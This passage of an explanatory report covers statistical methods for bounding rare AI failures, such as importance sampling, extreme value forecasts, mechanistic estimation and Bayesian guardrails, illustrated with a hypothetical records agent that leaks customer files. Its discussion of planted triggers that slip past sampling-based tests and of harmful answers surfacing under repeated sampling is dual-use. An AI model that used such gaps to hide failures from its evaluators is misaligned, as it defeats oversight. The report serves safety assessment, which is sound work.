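Multiplying this by the 23% chance that a flawed system causes a violation in a month gives 0.98%. The second row is the worst case because a flaw with a much higher violation rate would probably have shown up in the tests, and one with a much lower rate would rarely cause a violation within a month. The engineers can therefore claim a monthly violation probability below 1%, whatever the flaw might be. The observer with no prior opinion needed 99 million tests to make the same claim.

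The saving depends on the engineers being 90% sure that there is no flaw. If they are only 50% sure, the worst case after the same tests is 6.7%, and they need about 27 million clean tests to reach 1%. Littlewood and Strigini argue that proofs and careful development are evidence that software is free of faults, more than evidence for any particular failure rate. This suits the method, which starts from confidence that there is no flaw. But they complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, so the company would have little to base its 90% on. The figure would be even harder to defend for the language model itself, because its output is partly random and it has some small chance of writing almost anything. The engineers can really make this claim only about the filter and the network around the model.

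A single violation in the tests would invalidate the argument because it would prove that the rate isn't zero. The engineers gave no opinion about other rates, so in the worst case the agent would break its rule almost every time. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that assessors can avoid this problem by also giving a probability that the rate lies within some low range above zero.

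Salako and Muhammad also show that the conservative method can require more testing than ordinary Bayesian inference. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 clean tests are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will be clean. When they kept only three probabilities from that prior and assumed the worst about everything else, they needed between about 39,000 and 47,000 tests. The method saves tests only when the assessors have strong evidence that the system is very reliable.

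### The evidence from driverless cars

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they match the human fatality rate. This is the 3/n rule applied to a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied conservative Bayesian inference to the same problem. In its example, the prior evidence reduced the required test distance from 275 million miles to 69 million, provided nobody died during the test. RAND had also calculated that demonstrating that cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths. With that many deaths, the conservative method required more miles than RAND's.

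Waymo's driverless mileage is now close to RAND's first figure. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

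The second reduction implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With three crashes, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 7.8 divided by the mileage, or about 0.03 serious crashes per million miles. The human rate is 0.21, so luck can't explain the difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the same city streets.

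Waymo's 271.3 million miles don't establish that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, but even with no deaths, the upper limit would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as RAND's human rate. One death would raise it to 1.7. Serious crashes are easier to draw conclusions about because they are about 20 times as common as deaths among human drivers. About 14 million miles without a serious crash would bring the upper limit for those crashes down to the human rate.

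The results also apply only to the kind of driving Waymo measured. Its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and its five areas get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The benefit varies even on these roads. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

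Crash figures can also miss violations of other rules. The taxis that drove into a closed stretch of freeway in November 2026 didn't hit anyone, so they added nothing to the crash count. To estimate how often its cars break the rule against entering closures, Waymo would have to count the closures they came to and how many they entered.

Most of these miles also came from earlier versions of the system. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from old mileage. Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough by using a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than the mileage. It then uses crash data from the road to check its process.

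### Dependent tests, early stopping and fixes

The 3/n rule counts independent tests, but testers often write a few thousand templates and fill in different names and dates. If the outcome depends only on the template, three million tests from 3,000 templates are worth no more than 3,000 tests, and the upper limit is one in 1,000. For less extreme cases, statisticians use an approximate formula for the effective number of tests:

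n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tests per template and ρ is the correlation between two tests from the same template, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With 1,000 tests per template and a ρ of 0.01, three million tests give about as much information as 273,000 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 11 in a million. If no test finds a violation, the testers can't measure ρ from the results and have to judge it from how they wrote the tests.

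*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when conservative Bayesian inference allows for dependence between tests and the prior evidence is weak, a growing number of clean tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in the system. One explanation is that a long clean run also fits a system whose failures come in long spells, none of which has started yet.

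Testers can also go wrong by stopping when the results look good. A team might plan three million tests, see one violation and continue to 4.7 million, then to 6.3 million if it sees a second, and so on down the earlier table. Each row of that table is correct for a number of tests fixed in advance, but extending the tests gives the agent several chances to pass. An agent with a violation rate of just over one in a million should fail at least 95% of the time. If the team will run up to 7.8 million tests, that agent passes about 11% of the time, and if the team sets no limit, the agent can pass much more often.

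Discarding a bad run and starting again is worse. If the violation rate is one in a million, the chance of getting at least one clean run in ten attempts is 40%. A team that wants to check its results more than once should plan the checks beforehand and divide the 5% among them. With two checks at 2.5% each, the first requires 3.7 million tests without a violation.

After a violation, engineers normally fix the cause and test again. If they rerun the same tasks, a clean result is weak evidence, because they have just changed the agent to pass them. They need new tasks from the same mix. (A developer who picks the best of several trained models with one set of tests has a similar problem, which the section on learning takes up.)

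The engineers also have to decide whether to count the results from before the fix. Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier analysis by Littlewood and Wright, who showed that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start again from zero. For the claim that takes 4,602 tests without a failure, one failure raises the total to 9,229 under the more cautious method. If the failure came on the 100th test, engineers who started again from zero would stop after only 4,702 tests.

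Even that assumption may be too optimistic, since a fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could make the system. Engineers can often check exactly what a fix changed in a small mail filter, but retraining a language model can change its behaviour on tasks unrelated to the original failure, so clean tests of the old version are weak evidence about the new one. If the company retrains the records agent every month and has no other evidence that the agent's behaviour stayed the same, it needs three million new clean tests each month to keep claiming a rate below one in a million.

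## Estimating violations too rare to appear in tests

Almost all of those three million tests would find no violation. Each clean test adds very little information, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer tests. They deliberately make violations more common and then correct the estimate to account for this, measure how close the system came to a violation, or calculate the probability from the numbers inside a network without running it. Any of these methods can give a probability for violations that have never appeared in ordinary tests. The result is usually an estimate rather than a bound, and it can be badly wrong if the system has a weakness that the method overlooks.

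### Rare inputs and rare outputs

In the notation used earlier for tasks, the violation rate is Σ u(x) g(x), where u(x) is how often case x occurs in use and g(x) is the chance of a violation in that case. This sum can be small because dangerous inputs are rare, or because dangerous outputs are rare whatever the input.

Suppose one version of the records agent leaks every time it reads a certain kind of email, which appears in one task in a million. Another version has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking on any task, because of randomness in its outputs. Both leak once in a million tasks on average, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them. If testers instead run one typical task a million times, the second version has a 63% chance of leaking at least once, while the first almost certainly won't leak.

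An attacker who finds the dangerous email can use it repeatedly. With the version that has rare outputs, the attacker would need nearly 700,000 attempts for an even chance of a leak. Real systems have both weaknesses, usually mixed together, because some inputs make a bad output much more likely without making it certain.

### Importance sampling

The standard method for rare outputs is importance sampling. Testers take samples from an altered model that violates the rule often, then weight each sample by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Let P(y) be the probability that the original gives output y, Q(y) the probability that the altered model gives it, and h(y) equal 1 if y is a violation and 0 if it isn't. Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) changes nothing, so:

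violation rate = Σ P(y) h(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)] × h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over outputs of the altered model. With k samples from that model, the estimate is:

(1/k) × Σ [P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ)] × h(yᵢ)

Suppose 40% of the altered model's samples are violations, and their mean weight P/Q is 2.5 in a million. The estimated violation rate for the original model is then 0.4 × 2.5 in a million, or one in a million. If all the violations had the same weight, 1,000 samples would give a standard error of about 4% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 670 million runs to match that precision.

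The formula is correct only if the altered model can produce every violation that the original can. Suppose the original also leaks nine times in a million by pasting account numbers into replies, but the altered model never does this. The true rate is ten in a million, but the estimate will settle at one in a million however many samples the testers take.

An altered model that very occasionally produces the missing violation is hardly better in practice than one that never does. If it pastes account numbers once in 10,000 samples, the formula is correct on average, but more than 90% of tests with 1,000 samples will contain no such case and give an estimate of about one in a million. The rest will give about 90 in a million or more. Testers can't detect the problem from the usual standard error, because in most tests they see about 400 similar violations and calculate an error of 4%. Taking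 a tenth of their samples from the original model would make every violation possible again, but a nine-in-a-million violation would turn up among those samples in fewer than one in 1,000 tests of that size.

Importance sampling can show that a known kind of violation is rare, but it gives weak evidence that no other kind exists. Ordinary tests are less efficient, but their 3/n limit from the last section covers every kind of violation the judge can recognise, including ones nobody thought of.

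### Rare harmful answers from language models

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure rare harmful answers. They first showed how much a single answer can miss. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful queries, without tricks to get round the safety training. In one test, each model answered each query once, always choosing the most likely next word (a "greedy" answer). In the other, it answered each query 10,000 times with the usual randomness. The table shows the share of queries that got at least one harmful answer.

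| Model | Single greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of queries that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, not the share of answers that were harmful. Repeated sampling can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per query.

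With so many samples, even a very good judge could produce figures like these by mistake. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would have at least one flagged answer for 63% of the queries. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge did better than that. Even if every flag for that model was false, the error rate was only about two in 100,000, which would explain flags on 18% of queries but not 74%. The judge may have erred more often on some models' answers than on others'.

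Angell and colleagues then took 1,000 samples per query from an altered version of each model and compared the weighted estimates with those from the 10,000 ordinary samples. The two mostly agreed, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer. The method also worked for estimating flattery and made-up facts in answers to innocent questions, and it helped most when the behaviour was rarest.

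The comparison excludes queries that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, which for Olmo-3-7B is more than four-fifths of the queries. It therefore provides little evidence about rates below about one in 10,000, the range that matters for the records agent.

A 10- to 20-fold reduction would bring the agent's 300 million tests down to between 15 and 30 million. The reduction should be larger for rarer events, as in the invented example above, but long tasks make it smaller. Angell and colleagues didn't test conversations, but they suggest simulating the user and multiplying the weights from each turn. Small differences between the original and altered models then build up. If each step of a task multiplies the weight by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances, then after 50 steps a few samples have enormous weights and most have almost none. The testers then need about 70,000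 times as many samples as they would with equal weights. An agent that takes hundreds of steps would be much harder still to test, unless the altered model differs from the original only at a few important moments.

The testers also need the probability that the original model assigned to each output. A developer has these probabilities, but a company that rents a model over the internet often doesn't.

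### Following a trend from less safe models

Testers can avoid the weights by measuring how quickly violations become rarer as a model gets safer. Pernice and Aranguri did this in 2026, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, with a series of increasingly safe models ending with the model of interest, Qwen 3 4B. Once the violation rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line along the series. They measured the rate where violations were common and extended the line to estimate the rate for Qwen 3 4B.

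For example, if three evenly spaced models in the series violate a rule 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, and the original model is two steps further along, its predicted rate is one in 100,000. Testers can measure all three rates with a few thousand runs per model.

Pernice and Aranguri started from 200 harmful prompts and kept those that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. They then tried to predict which of these prompts would get at least one harmful answer in 100,000 runs. Their method sorted the prompts as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs, and better than importance sampling did. Sorting prompts is easier than estimating their rates, because a method that put every rate ten times too low could still get the order right.

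They describe the straight line as an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere. It would fail for the records agent if some leaks did not depend on how safe the model was. Suppose a faulty address book causes a leak once in 10,000 tasks for every model in the series. The fault would barely affect the measured rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, so extending the line would still give an estimate of one in 100,000, about a tenth of the true rate.

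### Searching for rare inputs

Sampling many answers to the same email won't reveal a different email that makes the agent leak. Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studied this problem in isolation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. ARC tries to predict the behaviour of neural networks from their internal workings. Wu and Hilton had each model always choose its most likely next token (a word or a piece of one), so its output depended only on the input. The task was to estimate how often a random input would lead the model to a particular target token.

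Wu and Hilton used three language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbles of English words. The targets had true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these with about 4.3 billion runs for each kind of input, then gave each estimator as much computing power as 65,536 runs would use. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would almost always have returned an estimate of zero.

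Two of their estimators apply importance sampling to inputs. They sample inputs that lead to the target more often than those inputs really occur, then give each one less weight to correct for this. To find such inputs, they calculate how changing a token in the input would change the score that the model gives the target as the next token. The first estimator adjusts each position in the input separately, which works poorly if the target appears only when, say, the last two tokens match. The second takes a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that raise the target's score, so it can find such combinations. The first estimator did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

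Their other estimators use activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. One splits each activation into a part that pushes towards the target and a remainder, then combines the first part from each sample with the remainder from every sample. This gives n² combinations from n real samples, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target.

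This assumes that the two parts are independent. Suppose a target appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large in one sample out of 1,000. One in a million of the artificial combinations will have both, so the estimate is one in a million. But if the two parts tend to be large on the same inputs, the true rate could be one in 5,000, and a test of 1,000 samples would still probably contain no example. Multiplying the failure rates of two filters is the same mistake if the filters tend to miss the same inputs.

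A simpler estimator, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, barely beat guessing the same number for every target. In Wu and Hilton's comparison, the two input searches performed best, followed by the method of recombining activations.

Searching for inputs can't always work. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into an apparently random string of 256 bits, and nobody knows how to find a text that gives a chosen string. If someone built an agent to leak only when the SHA-256 string of an email begins with 40 zeros, a search guided by the model's scores would be no better than trying emails at random. But anyone who could see this mechanism would know that the rate is one in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. Wu and Hilton used a similar example to argue that methods based on a model's internal workings are worth pursuing even though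 they did worse in the comparison.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

An event with a probability of one in a million can be the end of a chain of six events that each have a probability of 10%, given the one before. Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of each link and multiplies them:

P(score ≥ L₆) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L₆ | score ≥ L₅)

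The score measures how close a case is to a violation, and L₁ to L₆ are rising thresholds, the last of which is the violation itself. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this idea to the activations of the same three models. Their score is the gap between the target token's score and that of its strongest rival. The method works like this:

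1. Start with a set of typical activations and calculate the score of each.
2. Set a threshold that only some of them reach, and record the share that do.
3. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes one below the threshold and favouring those that keep it close to typical activations.
5. Repeat with a higher threshold until the target wins, then multiply the recorded shares.

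With 1,000 activations in the set, six rounds can estimate a probability of one in a million, since each round only estimates a share of about 10%, which is easy. Step 4 takes the most computing, because the copies have to change enough to stop resembling each other. Parulekar and Liu's method needs considerably more computing than recombining activations.

On the same targets, which had probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, the two input searches often found nothing for the rarest and returned zero. Recombining activations never returned zero, but its estimates were too high, and more so the rarer the target. The splitting method's estimates were centred closest to the true values but were more scattered.

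This seems to contradict Wu and Hilton, who ranked the input searches first. One reason for the difference is that they corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly to get rid of estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu compared the methods without that correction, because a developer who knew the true probabilities wouldn't need an estimate.

The ranking also depends on how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. If the true probability is p and the estimate is r, Wu and Hilton's penalty was:

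p/r − ln(p/r) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu designed a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates. When they penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, splitting did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly the same on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more, recombination did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

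A company deciding whether to switch on the records agent would probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, since an estimate that is too low could lead it to expose customers' data. A developer choosing which of 200 reported weaknesses to fix first would be better off with the more accurate method. But a method that overestimates on these small models may not do so on another model, so the company couldn't treat the result as an upper bound. Parulekar and Liu say that their method doesn't certify anything.

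The evidence also has problems. For the rarest targets, even 4.3 billion runs produced the target only about four times, so the "true" probability was uncertain by nearly 50%. The splitting method can find activations that no actual text would produce. All of these results come from models with four layers or fewer, where the inputs were random strings of tokens and the event was a single token. Extending the method to the records agent would require a score for how close the agent is to a leak. Opening a customer file and starting an email to an outside address might count as steps toward a leak, but an agent that leaks in a single unexpected action would skip them.

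### Forecasting from the worst cases seen

Engineers who design flood defences want to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from records of perhaps a century. Extreme value theory lets them extrapolate from the largest floods on record. It rests on a mathematical result that, under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of only three types of curve, whatever the rest of the data look like.

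Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the theory to predict the most dangerous query that a model would meet among many thousands, based on a few hundred. They first measured g(x), the chance that query x produces the unwanted behaviour, for each test query. Even if no query has produced the behaviour, some come closer than others, and this is where the extra information comes from. They then converted each probability into a score:

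s = −ln(−ln g)

On one of the three types of curve, called the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above s falls in a straight line as s rises. Jones and colleagues fitted that line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of queries above s) = a × s + b

To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solved for s. In the invented example below, the testers of the records agent have measured the first two rows with 1,000 emails.

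| Emails received | Chance of a leak from the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The probabilities in the first two rows are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so ten times as many emails reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast assumes that every further tenfold increase reduces it by another third. In a month with a million emails, the company should then expect to receive one with about a 6.5% chance of causing a leak, even though the worst email in the tests had only a 1 in 10,000 chance.

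Jones and colleagues mainly tested queries that asked Anthropic's Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a range of sample sizes, forecasts from their extreme-value method, which used only the top ten scores, were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. The extreme-value forecasts still missed by a factor of about 50 on average, so some of them must have been very far off. The simpler method's forecasts missed by a factor of about 250 on average.

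For most of these experiments, g(x) was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass to calculate, though the model could have given the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted those with a telltale keyword. Those forecasts were also fairly accurate, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, for which they varied the instructions a developer might give the model.

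Importance sampling can supply better values of g(x), and Angell and colleagues used it this way. They took 7,725 rewordings of their harmful queries, estimated g(x) for 30% of them, and predicted how dangerous the worst of the remainder would be. If F is the share of queries with a g(x) of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is:

1 − F^n

The predictions were close to the results, but the researchers appear to have split the data by individual rewording rather than by query. If so, nearly every query in the second group also had a few rewordings in the first, which made the test easier than predicting responses to entirely new queries.

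An extreme-value forecast depends heavily on ten measurements, so an unlucky sample can skew it, and a sample of 100 may not include the tail. It also assumes that future queries will come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test it on attackers who adapt or on users who find new uses for a model, and they never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Forecasting from 1,000 test emails to the records agent's million emails a month already reaches that limit. Pernice and Aranguri add that the straight line may reflect variation among the prompts in a particular dataset more than it reflects the model.

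The theory also can't predict violations that have a different kind of cause from those in the sample. A century of records of ordinary floods can't show what would happen if a dam broke. Similarly, if one email in 100,000 contains a planted trigger that always makes the agent leak, the ten worst of 1,000 ordinary emails won't reveal it, however well the line fits.

### Estimating from the network's structure

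Finding such a trigger without running into it requires looking inside the network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) argues for this with an example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions are all true, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the catastrophe has a probability of one in 10^18. Testers would need about 10^18 runs to see it once, but only about three million to roughly estimate the probability of each condition.

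The estimate depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. ARC wants to get this knowledge from the network's structure, as an explanation that an algorithm can use. The explanation might be as long as the network itself and meaningless to a human reader. ARC calls this kind of estimate "mechanistic". It deduces a probability from how the network works, whereas sampling relies on the tested cases being representative. For example, suppose 100 random inputs to a network all give an output of 1. Someone using sampling would conclude that nearly all inputs do. A mechanistic estimator that had no explanation for the pattern, and had previously estimated an average output of 0, would use 1 for those 100 inputs and still use 0 for the rest.

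A mechanistic estimator can perform badly if its explanation of the network is poor. ARC conjectures that every network has a reasonably short explanation that would let a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling, on average, with the same computing time. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The argument for it is that a pattern too strong to be chance must have some cause in the network, and the explanation can describe that cause. ARC expects that an estimator that never does worse than sampling would do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. Nobody has proved the principle, and "mechanistic" doesn't yet have a formal definition. To use the principle in practice, someone would also have to find the explanation with a reasonable amount of computation, perhaps by building it up during training.

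By the end of 2025, ARC had a method for the simpler problem of estimating what share of directions in a high-dimensional space lie on the correct side of many random planes. It had also made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. Its researchers had moved from small language models to networks with random weights because the latter are easier to analyse, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*.

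The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which each unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the previous layer and applies a simple function to it. A "random" MLP has the weights it would have before any training.

The probability that a unit produces a rare output can be estimated without running it. Suppose the unit computes 0.6x + 0.8y, where x and y are independent and follow the standard bell curve. The sum follows the same curve, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so we can use a table of the bell curve to find that it exceeds 4.75 about once in a million times. The probability that it exceeds 6, about one in a billion, is just as easy to look up.

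In later layers the values no longer follow an exact bell curve and are no longer independent. Wu and colleagues therefore carry a summary of how the values are distributed from layer to layer. It contains the averages, variances and correlations between pairs of units, and if necessary higher-order patterns among three or four units at a time. Statisticians call these quantities cumulants. Each further order makes the estimate more accurate in a wide network but takes more computing.

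Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their method reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width of the network. The proof covers a slightly different family of networks from the one in the experiments. In the experiments, with 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. The advantage was greater for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, the method had a typical error under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, where sampling would nearly always have returned zero. It still beat the alternatives for events up to almost 100 times rarer.

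The method works less well on deeper networks. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling at that width. It also often has a longer actual running time than sampling, because the researchers haven't optimised the program. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes in the later rounds.

Training is the larger obstacle. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method starts from a bell curve and corrects for the simplest departures from it. The complicated departures are small enough to ignore in a network with random weights, but training can make a few of them very important. A planted trigger would be one example, since it is a precise combination of many units that almost never occurs by chance but decides the output when it does. ARC hopes to keep track, during training,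 of which complicated departures matter, but it doesn't yet have an algorithm for this.

If this approach succeeds, developers could use the estimates to train a model as well as to test it. Ordinary training adjusts a network using examples, so a catastrophe that never appears in them has no effect on the network. Training the network to minimise the catastrophe's estimated probability could make it less likely without any example. In a first attempt on very small networks, Wu and colleagues found that this worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

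Applying any of this to the records agent would also require a formula for its inputs, like the bell curves for x and y. The company has only an archive of past emails, and Wu and colleagues say they haven't solved the problem of inputs known only through examples.

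## Bounding risk when the right model of the world is unknown

An archive of past emails fits many accounts of how a company's staff, software and attackers behave, and an action by the records agent that is harmless under some accounts may leak a customer's file under others. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping every account that is still plausible and judging each action by a pessimistic one. A guardrail would repeat this calculation whenever the agent proposed an action and block the action if the risk was too high, so nobody would have to check every possible input in advance.

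One illustration of the problem is a committee of wise people who each have a different theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Following the majority is risky because it may outvote the member who is right. Taking the highest risk that any member predicts never underestimates the risk, since the correct prediction can't be higher than that. But some theories are much less plausible than others, so the method has to account for how well each one fits the data.

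### Three theories about one email

A theory, written τ, gives a probability to everything the company might observe. In the terms used earlier, it is a candidate world model. Each theory starts with a prior probability P(τ), and the data D change it by Bayes' rule:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

P(D | τ) is the probability of the data under the theory, and P(τ | D) is the posterior. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results to add up to 1. Each theory also gives a probability of harm, P(H = 1 | x, τ, D), where x is the proposed action and its context, and H is 1 if harm happens and 0 if it doesn't.

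Suppose the records agent is about to send a customer's file to an address that the company directory lists as a colleague's. The company has three theories about the directory and gave each a prior probability of 1/3. All the figures are invented.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that this email leaks the file |
|---|---|---|
| The directory is accurate | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Some entries are out of date | 0.25 | 0.02 |
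| An intruder has altered entries | 0.05 | 0.4 |

Since the priors were equal, the posteriors differ only because of the data, which were 14 times as probable with an accurate directory as with an altered one. The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is:

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0257

That average is the right figure for someone who trusts the weights. But if an intruder has altered the directory, the risk is 40%, about 16 times the average. Bengio and colleagues want an upper bound on the risk that holds whichever theory is true.

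### When the observations are i.i.d.

The simplest result assumes that the observations are i.i.d. and that the true theory, τ*, is on the list with a prior above zero. The list can be countably infinite, but no two theories on it may make identical predictions. Under these assumptions, the posterior on τ* approaches 1 as the data accumulate, and from some number of observations N onward, τ* has the highest posterior.

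From then on, the guardrail can pick the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. If τ̃ is that theory:

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D)

τ̃ has the largest product, so its product is at least as large as the truth's. Since its posterior is no higher than the truth's, its harm probability can't be lower, which proves the bound. In the directory example, the products are 0.0007, 0.005 and 0.02, so the guardrail would pick the altered directory and report a risk of 40%.

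The company can't tell whether it has reached N, and Bengio and colleagues give no general figure for it. They do show that each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's posterior to a rival's by a fixed amount on average. That amount can be tiny. Suppose the agent truly leaks once in a million tasks, and a rival theory puts the rate at two in a million but agrees with the true theory about everything else. Making the true theory 100 times as probable as this rival would take about 15 million tasks on average, or 15 months of the agent's work.

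Theories that disagree about common events are much easier to tell apart. If an intruder had altered the directory, many ordinary emails would go to unfamiliar addresses, and the company might confirm or reject the theory within a day without seeing a leak. The Bayesian approach could improve most on counting violations in such cases, because it can learn about a rare harm from everyday events with the same cause.

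### When the observations are not i.i.d.

An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, and attackers change their methods, so the true theory may never get the highest posterior probability. For example, two theories might agree about everything the company has seen so far and differ only about next month. But with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never drops below δ times its prior, however long the agent runs.

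Let W be 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory, meaning the one that generates the data. W never rises on average as data come in. For example, suppose a coin is fair, and the only rival theory is that it always lands heads. Each theory has a prior of 1/2, so W starts at 2. If the first toss is heads, the posterior on the true theory falls to 1/3 and W rises to 3. If it is tails, the rival theory is ruled out, the posterior on the true theory rises to 1 and W falls to 1. The two results are equally likely, so the average of W is still 2.

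Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 10% chance of ever rising tenfold, an investor could buy the stock, sell it if that happened and make money on average. The chance must therefore be at most 10%, which is a case of Ville's inequality. When W rises tenfold, the posterior on the truth has fallen to a tenth of its prior. In the coin example, it would have to fall from 50% to 5%, which takes five heads in a row and has a 3% chance.

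The general limit can't be much tighter. Suppose the first observation had probability δ under the true theory and probability 1 under its rival, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. If the true theory's prior was small, its posterior falls to about δ times that prior and stays there.

Two bounds on harm follow. In the weaker one, i is any theory on the list and i* is the true one:

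P(H = 1 | x, i*, D) ≤ max over i of [P(i | D) × P(H = 1 | x, i, D)] / (δ × P(i*))

The maximum is at least as large as the true model's product, and dividing that product by the true model's posterior gives the true risk. The posterior is unknown, but with probability at least 1 − δ it is no smaller than δ × P(i*), so dividing the maximum by δ × P(i*) gives an upper bound on the risk. In the directory example, the largest product is 0.02. For 90% confidence, δ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.02 / (0.1 × 1/3), or 60%. For 95% confidence, the bound is 120%, which is uninformative because risk can't exceed 100%.

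The stronger bound ignores theories that have become too improbable. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and chooses a cut-off α between 0 and 1. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α < δ × P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth is among the theories kept at every step, and:

P(H = 1 | x, i*, D) ≤ the highest P(H = 1 | x, i, D) among the theories kept

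This works because the combined posterior never exceeds 1, so the guardrail keeps every theory with a posterior of at least α. In the directory example, the choice of cut-off makes a large difference:

| Cut-off α | Theories kept | Bound on the risk | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Accurate, out of date | 0.02 | Just under 70% |
| 0.03 | All three | 0.4 | About 90% |

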